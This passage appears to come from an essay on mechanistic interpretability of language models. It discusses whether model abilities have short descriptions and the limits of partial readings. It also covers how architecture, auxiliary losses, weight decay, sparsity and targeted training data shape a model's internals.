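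A mechanism can be easy to understand even if its full description is long. "The network looks up each label in a memorised table" is a short and useful account, even when the table is long. Much of what language models know, such as people's birthdays, may be like this. A harder case would be an ability that depends on thousands of weak rules of thumb, all of which affect every answer and none of which makes sense alone. A complete account of that ability might be too long for anyone to understand.

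Nobody has shown that any particular ability of a language model lacks a short description. This would be hard to show because failing to find a short description doesn't prove that there is none, and no general procedure can determine the shortest description of an arbitrary object. The methods' successes come from the quarter of prompts that gave satisfying graphs and from circuits that looked simple, so we can learn little from them about the cases where the methods failed.

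A partial reading may be enough for practical purposes. Creel argues that one kind of transparency can serve a particular goal when full transparency is out of reach. An engineer who wants to know whether a model recognises a safety test doesn't need to know how it conjugates verbs. But a partial reading can show that something is present much more easily than it can show that something is absent.

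### What programmers do control

Programmers do have some influence over a model's internals. Their choice of architecture affects what the model learns, as the differences between networks for modular addition showed. They can also add auxiliary losses, which led a Transformer to store the running sums it needed for multiplication. In toy models, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that changing the weight decay changes how much the features overlap. Programmers can constrain the weights more strongly by forcing some of them to zero.

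Training data can shape internals in a more targeted way. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when it was not interrupted, although the training had never rewarded better behaviour there. After training, the lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity", and removing the corresponding directions undid most of the improvement.

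Programmers can use these methods to make some mechanisms more likely, but they can't tell from the methods which mechanism training has produced. Gao and colleagues chose what fraction of the weights would be zero, but still needed a day of work to understand each small circuit. Even in the multiplication model, where Bai and colleagues chose the quantity to store, the readouts showed only that the model had stored it. The researchers would have had to study the trained model to learn how the rest of the network used that quantity.
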